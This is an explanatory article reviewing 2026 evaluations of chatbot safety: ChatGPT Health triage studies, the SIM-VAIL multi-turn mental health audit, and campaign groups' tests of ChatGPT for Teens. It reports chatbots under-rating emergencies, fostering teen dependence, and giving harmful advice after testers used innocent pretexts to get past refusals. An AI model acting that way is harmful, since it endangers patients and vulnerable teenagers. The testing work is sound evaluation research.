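The mistakes on the mildest cases were overcautious, mostly advice to book an appointment. All 33 mistakes on emergencies were advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health did much better on the edge cases, where only 3 of 480 responses fell below the lowest acceptable level. Misleading remarks did have an effect in those cases, where the advice changed in 13.3 per cent of responses with such remarks and 3.3 per cent without them. Race and sex had no clear effect, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one.

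### Two illnesses behind the 52 per cent

The 64 emergency responses concern only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), which is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 mistakes. The error rate for DKA alone is 5 in 32, or 16 per cent.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Including these lowers the error rate from 52 per cent (33 of 64) to 17 per cent (33 of 192), which shows how much the rate depends on the choice of cases. Neither figure is the true rate for emergencies, because the researchers chose the six illnesses rather than sampling what patients ask about. The team ran the extra test on 27 January, so OpenAI may also have changed the product between the two tests.

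The large number of responses adds little evidence. One reviewer objected in the triage study's *Peer Review File* (2026) that the variants barely changed the advice, so the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". Sixteen near-copies of one asthma case can show that ChatGPT Health was consistent about that patient, but they reveal almost nothing more about how it handles other emergencies.

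Physicians also disagree about the asthma patient, a 36-year-old who has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with test results, ChatGPT Health noted that his carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay in such a case. A physician who worked on the later replication disagreed that the emergency department was the only acceptable choice. The original three physicians had cited guidelines and agreed closely with each other across the vignettes (Fleiss' kappa 0.90), so their view deserves more weight than one dissenter's. Still, most of the headline figure depends on this judgement, and a panel of emergency physicians from outside both teams could review it in an afternoon.

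### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner that links to a suicide and crisis line. In one scenario about a man with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal test results.

A reviewer asked whether this would hold in other cases, so the team added five scenarios. The banner was inconsistent in general, appearing for only 4 of 14 vignettes, and less reliably in the cases the researchers considered more serious.

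This result is more robust than the one about emergencies, because checking whether the banner appeared doesn't require interpreting an answer. The exam-style instructions were much the same in every message, so they can't easily explain why the banner appeared for some patients and not for others. Only a test of the app could have produced this finding, because the banner is part of the product, not the model. The main weaknesses are that there were only seven scenarios and that people in distress probably seldom paste in their blood results.

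### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of [ChatGPT Health's] performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said the tool is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access so far. The paper, by contrast, says the tool has reached millions.

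A reviewer had already raised a similar objection with Ramaswamy and colleagues, suggesting that they let ChatGPT Health answer freely and then sort the answers into the four levels. They kept the single-letter answers because these made the results reproducible, and listed the format as a limitation. They also argued that tidy clinical descriptions are an easy test, so performance with incomplete messages from real patients was "unlikely to be superior". But in their reply to the reviewers, they conceded that the direction of any difference would need testing. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told Healthcare Brew that people will realistically use the tool for triage even if OpenAI doesn't intend it.

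### The replication

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) then tested how much the format matters. ChatGPT Health was not available in the Sydney researchers' region, so they used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the API. The study therefore tested a different product and different models, since ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini that was not among them.

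Their first experiment, which used 17 new scenarios, seemed to show that the chatbots were not at fault. In the asthma scenario, the researchers kept the content the same and changed only the form of the answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across all the scenarios, accuracy rose from 63.6 per cent with the exam-style prompt to 70.1 per cent with messages in a patient's style. An early version of the paper, which contained only this experiment, attributed the errors to the format and not the models.

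The second experiment didn't bear this out. The researchers took the 60 original vignettes, using only the basic variant of each (a white man with no obstacle to care and no misleading remark), and gave them to six models in four formats:

- the exact original prompt, with the exam-style instructions, which the models answered correctly 81.8 per cent of the time
- the original wording without those instructions, so that the model could answer freely (80.6 per cent)
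- the same facts in a patient's own style, also with a free answer (78.7 per cent)
- the patient-style message with an order to reply with one letter (84.4 per cent).

This time, free-form answers to patient-style messages did slightly worse than exam answers, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their earlier claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage doesn't hold in general. The differences of a few points are less certain than the published p-values suggest, because the main test treats 360 pairs of model and case as independent when they all come from the same 60 cases.

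The format mattered much more in the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how often the chatbots told each patient to go to the emergency department at once. Two model graders classified the free-text answers, and where their counts differ, the table gives both. The figures for ChatGPT Health come from the original study and cover all 16 variants.

| Case | ChatGPT Health, exam prompt | Six models, exam prompt | Six models, original wording, free answer | Six models, patient's style, free answer | Six models, patient's style, one letter |
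|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| **Rated too low** | **51.6%** | **16.7%** | **35.4%** | **50.0%** | **20.8%** |

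### Why free answers scored badly

The free answers about DKA typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. On the scale, this advice falls between C, which allows up to 48 hours, and the more urgent D. The graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often chose C. They also applied this rule inconsistently. For the same six answers to the symptoms-only DKA case, one grader counted a single emergency recommendation and the other counted five.

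Every answer that the graders marked too low was a C, so the 50 per cent doesn't mean that the models told half of these patients to stay at home. But the format may also have changed the advice itself, since the models gave a new answer in each format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. A grader may also be right to penalise conditional advice, because a patient who is getting sicker has to take the readings, understand them and act on them.

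These results give some support to OpenAI's objection. By a rough keyword count, 60 per cent of the free answers to patient-style messages made emergency care conditional on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37 per cent asked the patient a question. A test that stops after one message doesn't show how the model would respond to the patient's reply.

### What each side has shown

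The asthma case with test results is the most informative row in the table. The six models received the same exam-style prompt as ChatGPT Health and always sent the patient to the emergency department, while ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16 variants. The format alone can't explain that gap. GPT-5 mini may have been a weaker model, or the product's hidden instructions may have made it less cautious. Instructions can affect accuracy. When the Sydney team told GPT-5.3 Instant to consider separately how serious a condition was and how soon it needed care, its accuracy reached 90.0 per cent, though only in a single run.

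Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that their 16.7 per cent should be compared with 1 in 4 rather than 51.6 per cent, because ChatGPT Health rated only one of the four basic variants too low. That count is correct, but it makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should. For the asthma patient with symptoms only, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department once in 16 times, and that was on the basic variant. Since the variants made little difference to the advice, the other 15 are a better guide to how it usually advised him.

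Ramaswamy and colleagues found a real and repeated weakness in how ChatGPT Health answered one asthma case in January 2026, and an unreliable crisis banner, but they did not show that it misses half of all emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that changing the format can triple the measured error rate of other models on the same four cases. Whether ChatGPT Health would have done better in an ordinary conversation remains untested, and their second experiment gives no particular reason to expect it. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have replied to the replication. An obvious next step would be to run GPT-5 mini through the same four formats, which would be cheap if the API still offers the model.

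Newer models may do better on breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions. If the responses are independent, the true rate could be between about 2 and 19 per cent. The cases and the product were different, so this result can't show that OpenAI has fixed ChatGPT Health.

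### SIM-VAIL

A single message is an even poorer test for mental health, where a chatbot may do harm slowly, through replies that each look kind. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), Veith Weilnhammer and his co-authors describe a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who asks whether something is contaminated. The chatbot reassures the user, who feels better for a while and then asks again, and the reassurance helps to keep the compulsion going. They call this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, or VAIL. The final version of the study, by Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, appeared in August. Its test, SIM-VAIL, looks for such loops by simulating whole conversations:

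1. The researchers combine five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, which is a strong fear of abandonment) with six things the user may want from the chatbot. The user may want to have beliefs confirmed, get permission for something risky, get reassurance, depend on the chatbot emotionally, play down symptoms, or glorify an extreme state of mind. This makes 30 profiles.
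2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the user. It receives one profile and an instruction to steer the chatbot towards a worrying reply while staying in character. It may not ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.
3. The conversation runs for up to ten turns. The simulated user can end it early once it judges that the chatbot has failed.
4. Claude Opus 4.5 grades the whole conversation and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each turn, on scales from 1 to 10. Thirteen of the scales concern mental health. One measures concerning behaviour in general, and others cover specific faults such as reinforcing false beliefs, encouraging dependence or responding badly to self-harm.
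5. The researchers run each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, which gives 30 × 9 × 3 = 810 conversations.

The simulated user is much more hostile to the chatbot than the one in Spiral-Bench. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against reading the results as estimates of how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

### Results by chatbot and by user

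On the general scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, which is almost the minimum. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest score. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but xAI's Grok models were an exception.

The type of user also mattered:

| | Most concerning replies | Middle | Least concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
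| Vulnerability | Psychosis, mania | Depression, insecure attachment | OCD |
| What the user wanted | To glorify extreme states, depend on the chatbot or get permission for something risky | To have beliefs confirmed or play down symptoms | To get reassurance |

These effects combined, so users with OCD usually got fairly safe replies, but not when they sought emotional dependence or help with a risky plan. The researchers also simulated healthy adults who wanted the same six things, and the chatbots behaved significantly better with them. This comparison, which studies of real chat logs often lack, suggests that the grader was not simply marking every warm reply as harmful.

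The low scores for OCD and for reassurance are slightly at odds with the theory, since reassuring a user with OCD is one of its examples of harm. The chatbots may have handled these users well, or a general scale of concerning behaviour may miss harm that looks like ordinary kindness. A reviewer of the study noted that most people who don't know how OCD works would offer reassurance too.

### Does the conversation get worse, or does the user?

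Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, and increased fastest with users who had mania or psychosis. But the researchers found four patterns among the conversations: some stayed safe, some got worse gradually, some went wrong almost at once, and some recovered.

Part of the increase may come from the test's design. The simulated user is designed to make the chatbot fail, so its later messages probably push harder than its early ones. A chatbot that would respond to a given message the same way at any point in the conversation could still look worse by turn eight.

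Two further experiments help separate the user's influence from the chatbot's. In each of 482 conversations, the researchers found the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply (a score of 7 or more). In one experiment, they replaced the user's message just before that reply with a calmer one and had the chatbot answer both versions. In the other, they replaced the reply itself with a safer one and let the conversation continue.

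Both changes helped, but a calmer user message appeared to help more than a safer chatbot reply. Dividing each reported t-statistic by the square root of 482 gives an average improvement of about 1.7 standard deviations for the calmer message and 0.4 for the safer reply. The comparison is rough, because the first experiment measures the chatbot's immediate answer and the second measures its next one, after the user has responded. Still, it suggests that pressure from the user's latest message explains a lot of the bad behaviour.

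The second experiment is the better evidence for a loop, because only the chatbot's words changed. Over the next five turns, the conversations with the safer reply scored about 0.4 points lower on the 10-point scale, with no clear sign of the benefit fading. The effect is modest, and it depends on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulates a vulnerable person's reaction to the safer reply. A real person might react differently.

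### What the clinicians checked

In the early version of the study, the only person who checked the grader's scores was Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist. The *Peer Review File* (2026) for SIM-VAIL records that the editors asked for more human checks, so the team recruited 27 doctors. Each doctor read about 16 isolated exchanges, each with one user message and the chatbot's reply, and rated how realistic the user was and how safe the reply was. The doctors did not know which chatbot had written each reply.

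The doctors gave the user messages an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1 per cent clearly artificial. On safety, the correlation between a doctor's rating and the grader's was 0.49, while the correlation between two doctors was 0.41. A correlation of 0.49 sounds weak, but the doctors' own disagreement limits how high it can go. If that disagreement is random, the grader's correlation with the average of a very large panel of doctors would be about

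0.49 / √0.41 = 0.77

which is respectable for such a subjective judgement.

The check shows that the doctors and the grader rank replies similarly, but the grader could still be too harsh or too lenient overall, because the researchers first subtracted each doctor's average rating. Few of the doctors were known to be specialists, and none identified themselves as a psychiatrist. Six were family doctors, one was an anaesthetist, and 17 gave no specialty.

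More importantly, the doctors never saw a whole conversation, although the study's main claim is about what happens over many turns. A message can be plausible on its own even if no real person would have the conversation it comes from. Weilnhammer graded 270 full conversations, and his grades agreed fairly well with the model's (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), but he had also helped write the profiles.

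### Claude testing Claude

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest chatbot in the study, also played the user and graded the individual turns, and another model from the same company graded the whole conversations. To check for bias, Weilnhammer and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade all the conversations again. Its scores correlated at 0.91 with the originals, and there was no general sign that either company's model favoured its own family. But in a separate test, models gave their own replies lower scores for concerning behaviour.

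The team also retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both user and grader. Claude's score worsened from 1.02 to 1.9 but was still better than GPT-5's 3.02. The team says this rules out favouritism as the reason for Claude's lead. That claim is too strong, because GPT-5's score comes from the original test, in which Claude was both user and grader. A fair comparison would retest all nine chatbots with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's lead is large enough that it would probably still come first, but its score might no longer be near-perfect.

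One of the senior researchers, Matthew Nour, has a post at Microsoft AI, and the team carried out the doctors' ratings as part of Microsoft's product development. Microsoft sells its own chatbot, Copilot. The paper mentions that people turn to Copilot for emotional support, but it isn't among the nine tested, so readers can't learn how it compares. Other authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and doesn't sell a chatbot. There is no sign that Microsoft influenced the results, and the team has published all the simulated conversations, so anyone can grade them again.

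### Realism and repeatability

Neither kind of simulated patient is very close to a real one. The triage vignettes are unusually precise about timing and doses, and half of them include clinical findings such as test results. The versions without results can also be unrealistic. For example, someone who knows they have type 1 diabetes will usually have a glucose meter, so they could easily include a reading in a message about possible DKA. SIM-VAIL's users write more naturally, but they try to trap the chatbot, which real people in distress don't usually do.

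Real users also introduce problems that neither test includes. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an earlier study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did far worse when human users supplied the information. Some users left out important details or misunderstood the answer, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single term. This supports Ramaswamy and colleagues' suspicion that results would be worse in real use than in their test, though follow-up questions might recover some of the missing details.

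The triage test is easier to repeat exactly because its prompts are fixed and public. The Sydney team could find the problem with the format only because Ramaswamy and colleagues had released everything. But companies can train their models on public prompts, and a good score means less once they have. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a commentary on chatbot testing, makes this point and gives SIM-VAIL as an example of the alternative.

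SIM-VAIL's simulated user writes new messages each time, which makes the test harder to memorise but less exact. About a quarter of the variation in scores came from differences between runs with the same profile and chatbot. Averaging three runs cut that share to a tenth. The test ran entirely through the API, so its scores may not reflect how the chatbots behave in their apps.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a design that would keep some advantages of both. The tester writes the patient's answers in advance and lets the chatbot ask questions before it gives advice. If the chatbot asks the patient with possible DKA for a glucose reading, it always gets the same number. If it asks for something the script doesn't cover, the patient can say they don't know. For the triage cases, the scale would also need a level for same-day care. Nobody appears to have run such a test on ChatGPT Health.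 OpenAI, which objected that a single message is not a conversation, would be in a good position to do so.

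## Testing ChatGPT's protections for teenagers

Two campaign groups tested ChatGPT's protections for teenagers in the second half of 2026. OpenAI objected that one group's test didn't reflect real use, and it had made the same objection to the triage study. The groups were checking whether OpenAI had kept a promise, so how to interpret their results depends largely on what it had promised.

### What OpenAI promised

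ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings, instructions, filters and features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts it takes to belong to users aged 13 to 17. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 18 August, the company made three promises that outsiders could test:

- ChatGPT would give age-appropriate replies, with extra protection on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sex.
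- It should avoid romantic language and anything that fosters emotional dependence or suggests that it is conscious or has feelings.
- Parents who had linked their account to their child's would receive safety alerts "in limited high-risk situations", with new alerts about eating disorders.

OpenAI's wording about alerts was once stronger. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), it said that trained staff would review possible cases of self-harm, and that if a teenager seemed to be in acute distress, "we will contact parents" by email, text and phone notification. It added that no system is perfect. The current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, warns that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns.

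OpenAI never strictly guaranteed an alert, but a parent could easily think it had. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advocates sensible use of digital media, told Harrison Dupré that parents would hear that "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble" (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026).

### Common Sense Media's assessment

The Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, ran the test and published it as *ChatGPT for Teens* on 7 October 2026. The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts through the app, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September, which let them compare the product before and after the launch. They registered most accounts as 13- to 17-year-olds, linked some of these to a parent's account, and generally kept the default settings.

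Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused romantic and sexual role-play, and it generally gave no instructions for self-harm or disordered eating. But the institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports five key areas of failure, the same number as the institute's own summary. OpenAI responded to most of them in statements to Fried, published in *Not safe for kids* (2026).

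| Area | What the testers found | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents | None from more than a dozen new accounts; four from accounts in longer use | Much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking |
| Help in a crisis | 26% of replies that should have named a source of help didn't | Its own larger-scale data show more hotline resources appearing for under-18s |
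| Emotional dependence | Replies to 168 personal and social prompts were mostly the same as before the launch | A general objection to the methods and findings |
| Schoolwork | Teenagers could ask for the answer or leave the tutoring mode their parents had scheduled | The flexibility is deliberate |
| Age detection | Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the user claimed to be 13 | A prediction can take up to two weeks |

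OpenAI has a good point about age detection. The testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, which is half the time the company says the system may need. However, the launch announcement doesn't mention this wait and says that users the system judges to be under 18 are "automatically placed" in the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that users get some added protection in the meantime, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. Running the same accounts for another week or two would have made this a much better test.

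The schoolwork dispute is mostly about what parents should expect. Both sides agree that a teenager can leave the tutoring mode, and according to OpenAI's help pages, the schedule controls how new chats start. The institute objects that parents will probably expect something stricter.

The institute's evidence on emotional dependence is mainly quotations. When a tester said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me", exactly as it had before the launch. It also named a favourite colour and said it was glad that the user enjoyed their chats. These replies seem inconsistent with OpenAI's promise. The institute also objects to phrases such as "I understand", which seems too strict, because a reply to a distressed teenager could sound cold without them. The comparison is good evidence that the launch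 changed little in this area, but it doesn't measure whether such replies make teenagers more dependent.

### Crisis referrals before and after the launch

The crisis results have clearer denominators. Before the test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental health prompts and picked 201 that called for a crisis resource. The testers sent these from linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded what each reply recommended.

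| The reply recommended | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| A trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The "more than one in four" that ChatGPT missed are the 26 per cent of replies with none of the first three. Only 6 per cent of all replies failed to suggest talking to an adult, so at least 20 of those 26 percentage points must be replies that suggested an adult but named no service. These replies still fail the psychiatrists' standard, and the failure could be serious for a teenager whose parents are part of the problem.

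The fall from 77 to 74 per cent is too small to distinguish from chance. The fall in hotline referrals is probably real, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 19 points, assuming the prompts are independent. The change varied a lot by subject. Referrals fell from 63 to 3 per cent for depression and from 88 to 77 per cent for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4 to 58 per cent for substance use.

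OpenAI's figures could be correct without contradicting the testers' findings. More hotline messages would appear if more teenagers used ChatGPT, if more of them discussed a crisis, or if ChatGPT gave hotlines to people who didn't need them. In the tests, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, though none of them called for one. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish the share of teenagers' crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared, before and after the launch.

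### How the testers checked the alerts

For the main alert test, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before starting a conversation. They divided the accounts evenly among four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them included explicit disclosures, but no alert arrived.

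Alerts did arrive from accounts the testers used for their wider set of prompts. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, another account produced two, each within an hour of testing on the subject. A parent needs a timely alert about each crisis but doesn't need one for every message, so it would be wrong to report those last two alerts as a rate of less than 1 per cent of the 251 crisis prompts sent from that account.

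The institute concludes that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. This is possible, but the new accounts were free, while the ones that produced alerts were paid. The older accounts had also been linked for longer, which matters because OpenAI told the institute that alerts can't start until about three hours after linking. The suicide alert that the institute reproduces also fits poorly with its claim that the accounts that produced alerts had weeks of history. That alert came from a test on 28 August, three days after the second testing period began, and the account was not the one used before the launch.

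ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press the findings were inaccurate because "the bulk" of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. The institute replied that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. It didn't say how many accounts were in each group, which is the most important number for judging OpenAI's objection.

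OpenAI mentioned the delay on a help page only after reviewing the institute's draft. Before that, a parent who linked the accounts one evening would have had no warning that the alerts wouldn't work until later that night.

### What a few failed alerts can show

If a company guarantees that parents will always receive an alert, one explicit disclosure that triggers no alert disproves the guarantee. If the system is only meant to be nearly perfect, a few failures are still strong evidence that it falls short. If alerts worked 95 per cent of the time and the trials were independent, the chance of three failures in a row would be about 1 in 8,000.

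The same three failures are weak evidence about how often alerts work. When none of n independent trials produces an alert, the highest alert rate compatible with the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of three trials produces an alert, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the alert rate is 63 per cent, so a system that alerts parents to more than half of all crises could fail all three. For 13 trials without an alert the limit is 21 per cent, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5 per cent.

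The formula also assumes that the trials fail independently. If every account was still being linked, all the failures had the same cause, and testing a hundred more accounts the same way would have added nothing. The useful n is therefore the number of accounts that had been linked for long enough. If there were six, the result is compatible with an alert rate as high as 39 per cent. That would still be a poor rate for a safety feature, but the result would not show that alerts never work on new accounts.

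A better test would link every account at least a day in advance and vary the payment plan and the chat history separately. Some accounts should have months of ordinary homework questions, because many real teenagers' accounts probably look like that. But a large test with a hundred invented crises might delay help for a teenager in danger, because OpenAI's trained reviewers look at serious self-harm concerns before an alert goes out.

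OpenAI could settle much of the dispute without a new test by publishing, with the testers' permission, when each account finished linking, whether the system flagged the conversation, and whether a reviewer decided against an alert. Outsiders can't tell whether the system missed a conversation or a reviewer saw it and dismissed it, and the two problems need different fixes.

### "Fake Friend"

The other group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), campaigns against online hate and disinformation. Its report *Fake Friend* (August 2025) combined two tests of GPT-4o that are easy to confuse.

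In the app, researchers opened free accounts as three invented 13-year-olds and entered 20 prompts from each, on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, or drugs and alcohol. They also followed up on ChatGPT's suggestions, and when it refused a request, they tried giving an innocent reason for it. ChatGPT gave a harmful answer to 45 of the 60 prompts.

The headline figure of 53 per cent came from the API, where the researchers sent each of the same 60 prompts 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 replies harmful. A researcher labelled a reply harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it included a warning. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped resolve disagreements.

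API requests don't come from a teenager's account, and the published method mentions no instruction giving the user's age. Apart from occasional prompts that mentioned a 13-year-old, the model had no indication that it might be answering a child. The 53 per cent therefore mostly measures how GPT-4o answered anyone who asked these questions. The prompts also varied in seriousness, from requests for dangerous instructions to a question about whether steroids make you taller.

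The 1,200 replies also amount to much less evidence than it might seem, because GPT-4o answered most of the 60 prompts harmfully either nearly every time or never. Only 36 prompts ever produced a harmful reply through the API, and 638 of the 720 replies to those prompts, or 89 per cent, were harmful. The overall percentage of harmful replies therefore depends heavily on which 60 prompts the researchers wrote.

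Imran Ahmed, the group's chief executive, told Education Week (2025) that "we weren't trying to trick ChatGPT". This is fair for the API test, which used fixed questions, but less so for the app test, whose method included finding ways past refusals. There is little doubt about the replies themselves. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against risky behaviour and then gave detailed plans for it anyway. OpenAI responded that its work on the chatbot was ongoing.

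### Can 53 per cent be compared with 41?

CCDH returned to the subject in November 2026 with a report called "Safety Not Found". Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of replies to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82 per cent when the testers used simple ways around refusals, and that alerts to parents failed "in almost all cases". The article gets the group's name wrong and doesn't state the number of prompts, who graded the replies, or whether they came from the app or the API. The alert tests must have used the app, because only linked ChatGPT accounts can produce alerts.

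It is also unclear whether the 82 per cent is a share of all the prompts or only of those the testers retried. If it is a share of all the prompts, and the testers retried only those ChatGPT had first answered safely, they got harmful answers to 41 of every 59 prompts they retried, or about 69 per cent. If it is a share of only the retried prompts, ChatGPT eventually gave a harmful answer to about 89 per cent of all prompts.

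The fall in harmful replies from 53 to 41 per cent between the two reports may not reflect an improvement by OpenAI, because a small change in the prompts could produce the same fall with no change to the model. If the researchers had replaced eight of the 36 prompts that drew harmful replies in 2025 with eight that GPT-4o always answered safely, its rate of harmful replies would have been about 41 per cent.

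In the 2025 app test, researchers could press ChatGPT after a refusal, and 75 per cent of the prompts led to a harmful answer. This figure is arguably a closer match for the 82 per cent in 2026, and comparing the two would suggest instead that the protections had become slightly worse. Neither comparison is sound enough to show a trend. The 2026 figures do suggest that harmful replies remained common on the prompts CCDH chose, and that a persistent teenager could get many more of them.

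### A fair before-and-after test

To measure whether OpenAI's protections have improved, a tester would need to change the product and keep everything else the same:

- The prompts, including any follow-up after a refusal, and the number of attempts at each.
- The route and the account. Both rounds should use the app, with the same registered age, payment plan, memory settings and link to a parent.
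- The grading. The same people should apply the same written rule to old and new replies mixed together, without knowing which are which.

In a test from October 2025, CCDH sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-4o and GPT-5 and found that GPT-5 was more likely to respond harmfully (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*). Kirgis and colleagues had found GPT-5 much safer in delusional conversations, so progress on one kind of harm may not carry over to another.

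OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, so nobody can repeat the 2025 tests on it, but the 60 prompts are public. The group could send them to ChatGPT for Teens and have one set of graders score the new replies alongside the 1,200 old ones. The prompts and grading would then be the same for both sets of replies, but the difference between the API and the app would remain.

Common Sense Media's comparison is better designed, since it used the same prompts on similar accounts a few weeks apart. Its main weakness, which the institute acknowledges, is that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model during those weeks. Testing adult accounts at the same times would have helped to separate the two:

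effect of teen version = (change on teen accounts) − (change on adult accounts)

Hotline referrals fell by 10 points on the teen accounts. If they had also fallen by 8 points on adult accounts, the teen version would account for only about 2 points of the drop, and the model would account for most of it. Removing the teen settings would then help little.

### Campaigners as testers

Common Sense Media and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) both want more regulation. Common Sense Media campaigns for state laws on children and AI. CCDH ran a petition titled *ChatGPT is exploiting vulnerable users. Help us stop it*. According to Newsroom America, CCDH says its "Fake Friend" research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. Alarming results are useful to such groups, so they have a reason to choose prompts that the chatbot is likely to handle badly, to define harm broadly and to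 put the worst number in the headline.

These incentives are a bigger problem for percentages and ratings than for individual replies. A screenshot of a harmful reply is good evidence whoever took it, especially when journalists have read the conversation. But CCDH's 53 per cent depends on its own choice of prompts and definition of harm. Common Sense Media's rating likewise depends on a threshold it set, that ChatGPT should name a source of help in at least 95 per cent of the cases that call for one. On suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT did so in 88 per cent of such cases both before and after the launch. A reader can accept that figure and still disagree that the product is unacceptable for every teenager.

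Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News. It also advised OpenAI on the parental controls in 2025, and OpenAI's announcement quoted Torney calling them "a good starting point". OpenAI checked the 2026 assessment for factual errors but had no say over its conclusions. The funding might have softened the institute's assessment, though there is little sign of this in its verdict.

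The institute also published results favorable to OpenAI, including the rise in replies that recommend a trusted adult and its clinicians' view that much of the crisis advice was sound. This makes its report more credible than one containing only failures. However, the institute didn't measure how well its graders agreed, and CCDH resolved its graders' disagreements without reporting how many there were. Both groups could answer much of the suspicion about their motives by releasing all the chatbot replies they collected, with identifying details removed, so that researchers with no stake in the campaign could grade them again.

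## Checking OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The campaigners tested how ChatGPT answered prompts they had chosen, so their results can't show how many real users are in crisis. Only OpenAI has the data to measure that. On 27 October 2025, the company published estimates in the post announcing improvements to ChatGPT's replies to people in distress.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
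|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI published only the percentages. Journalists, including Platformer in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, calculated the numbers of people from the figure of 800 million weekly users that the company had announced earlier that month.

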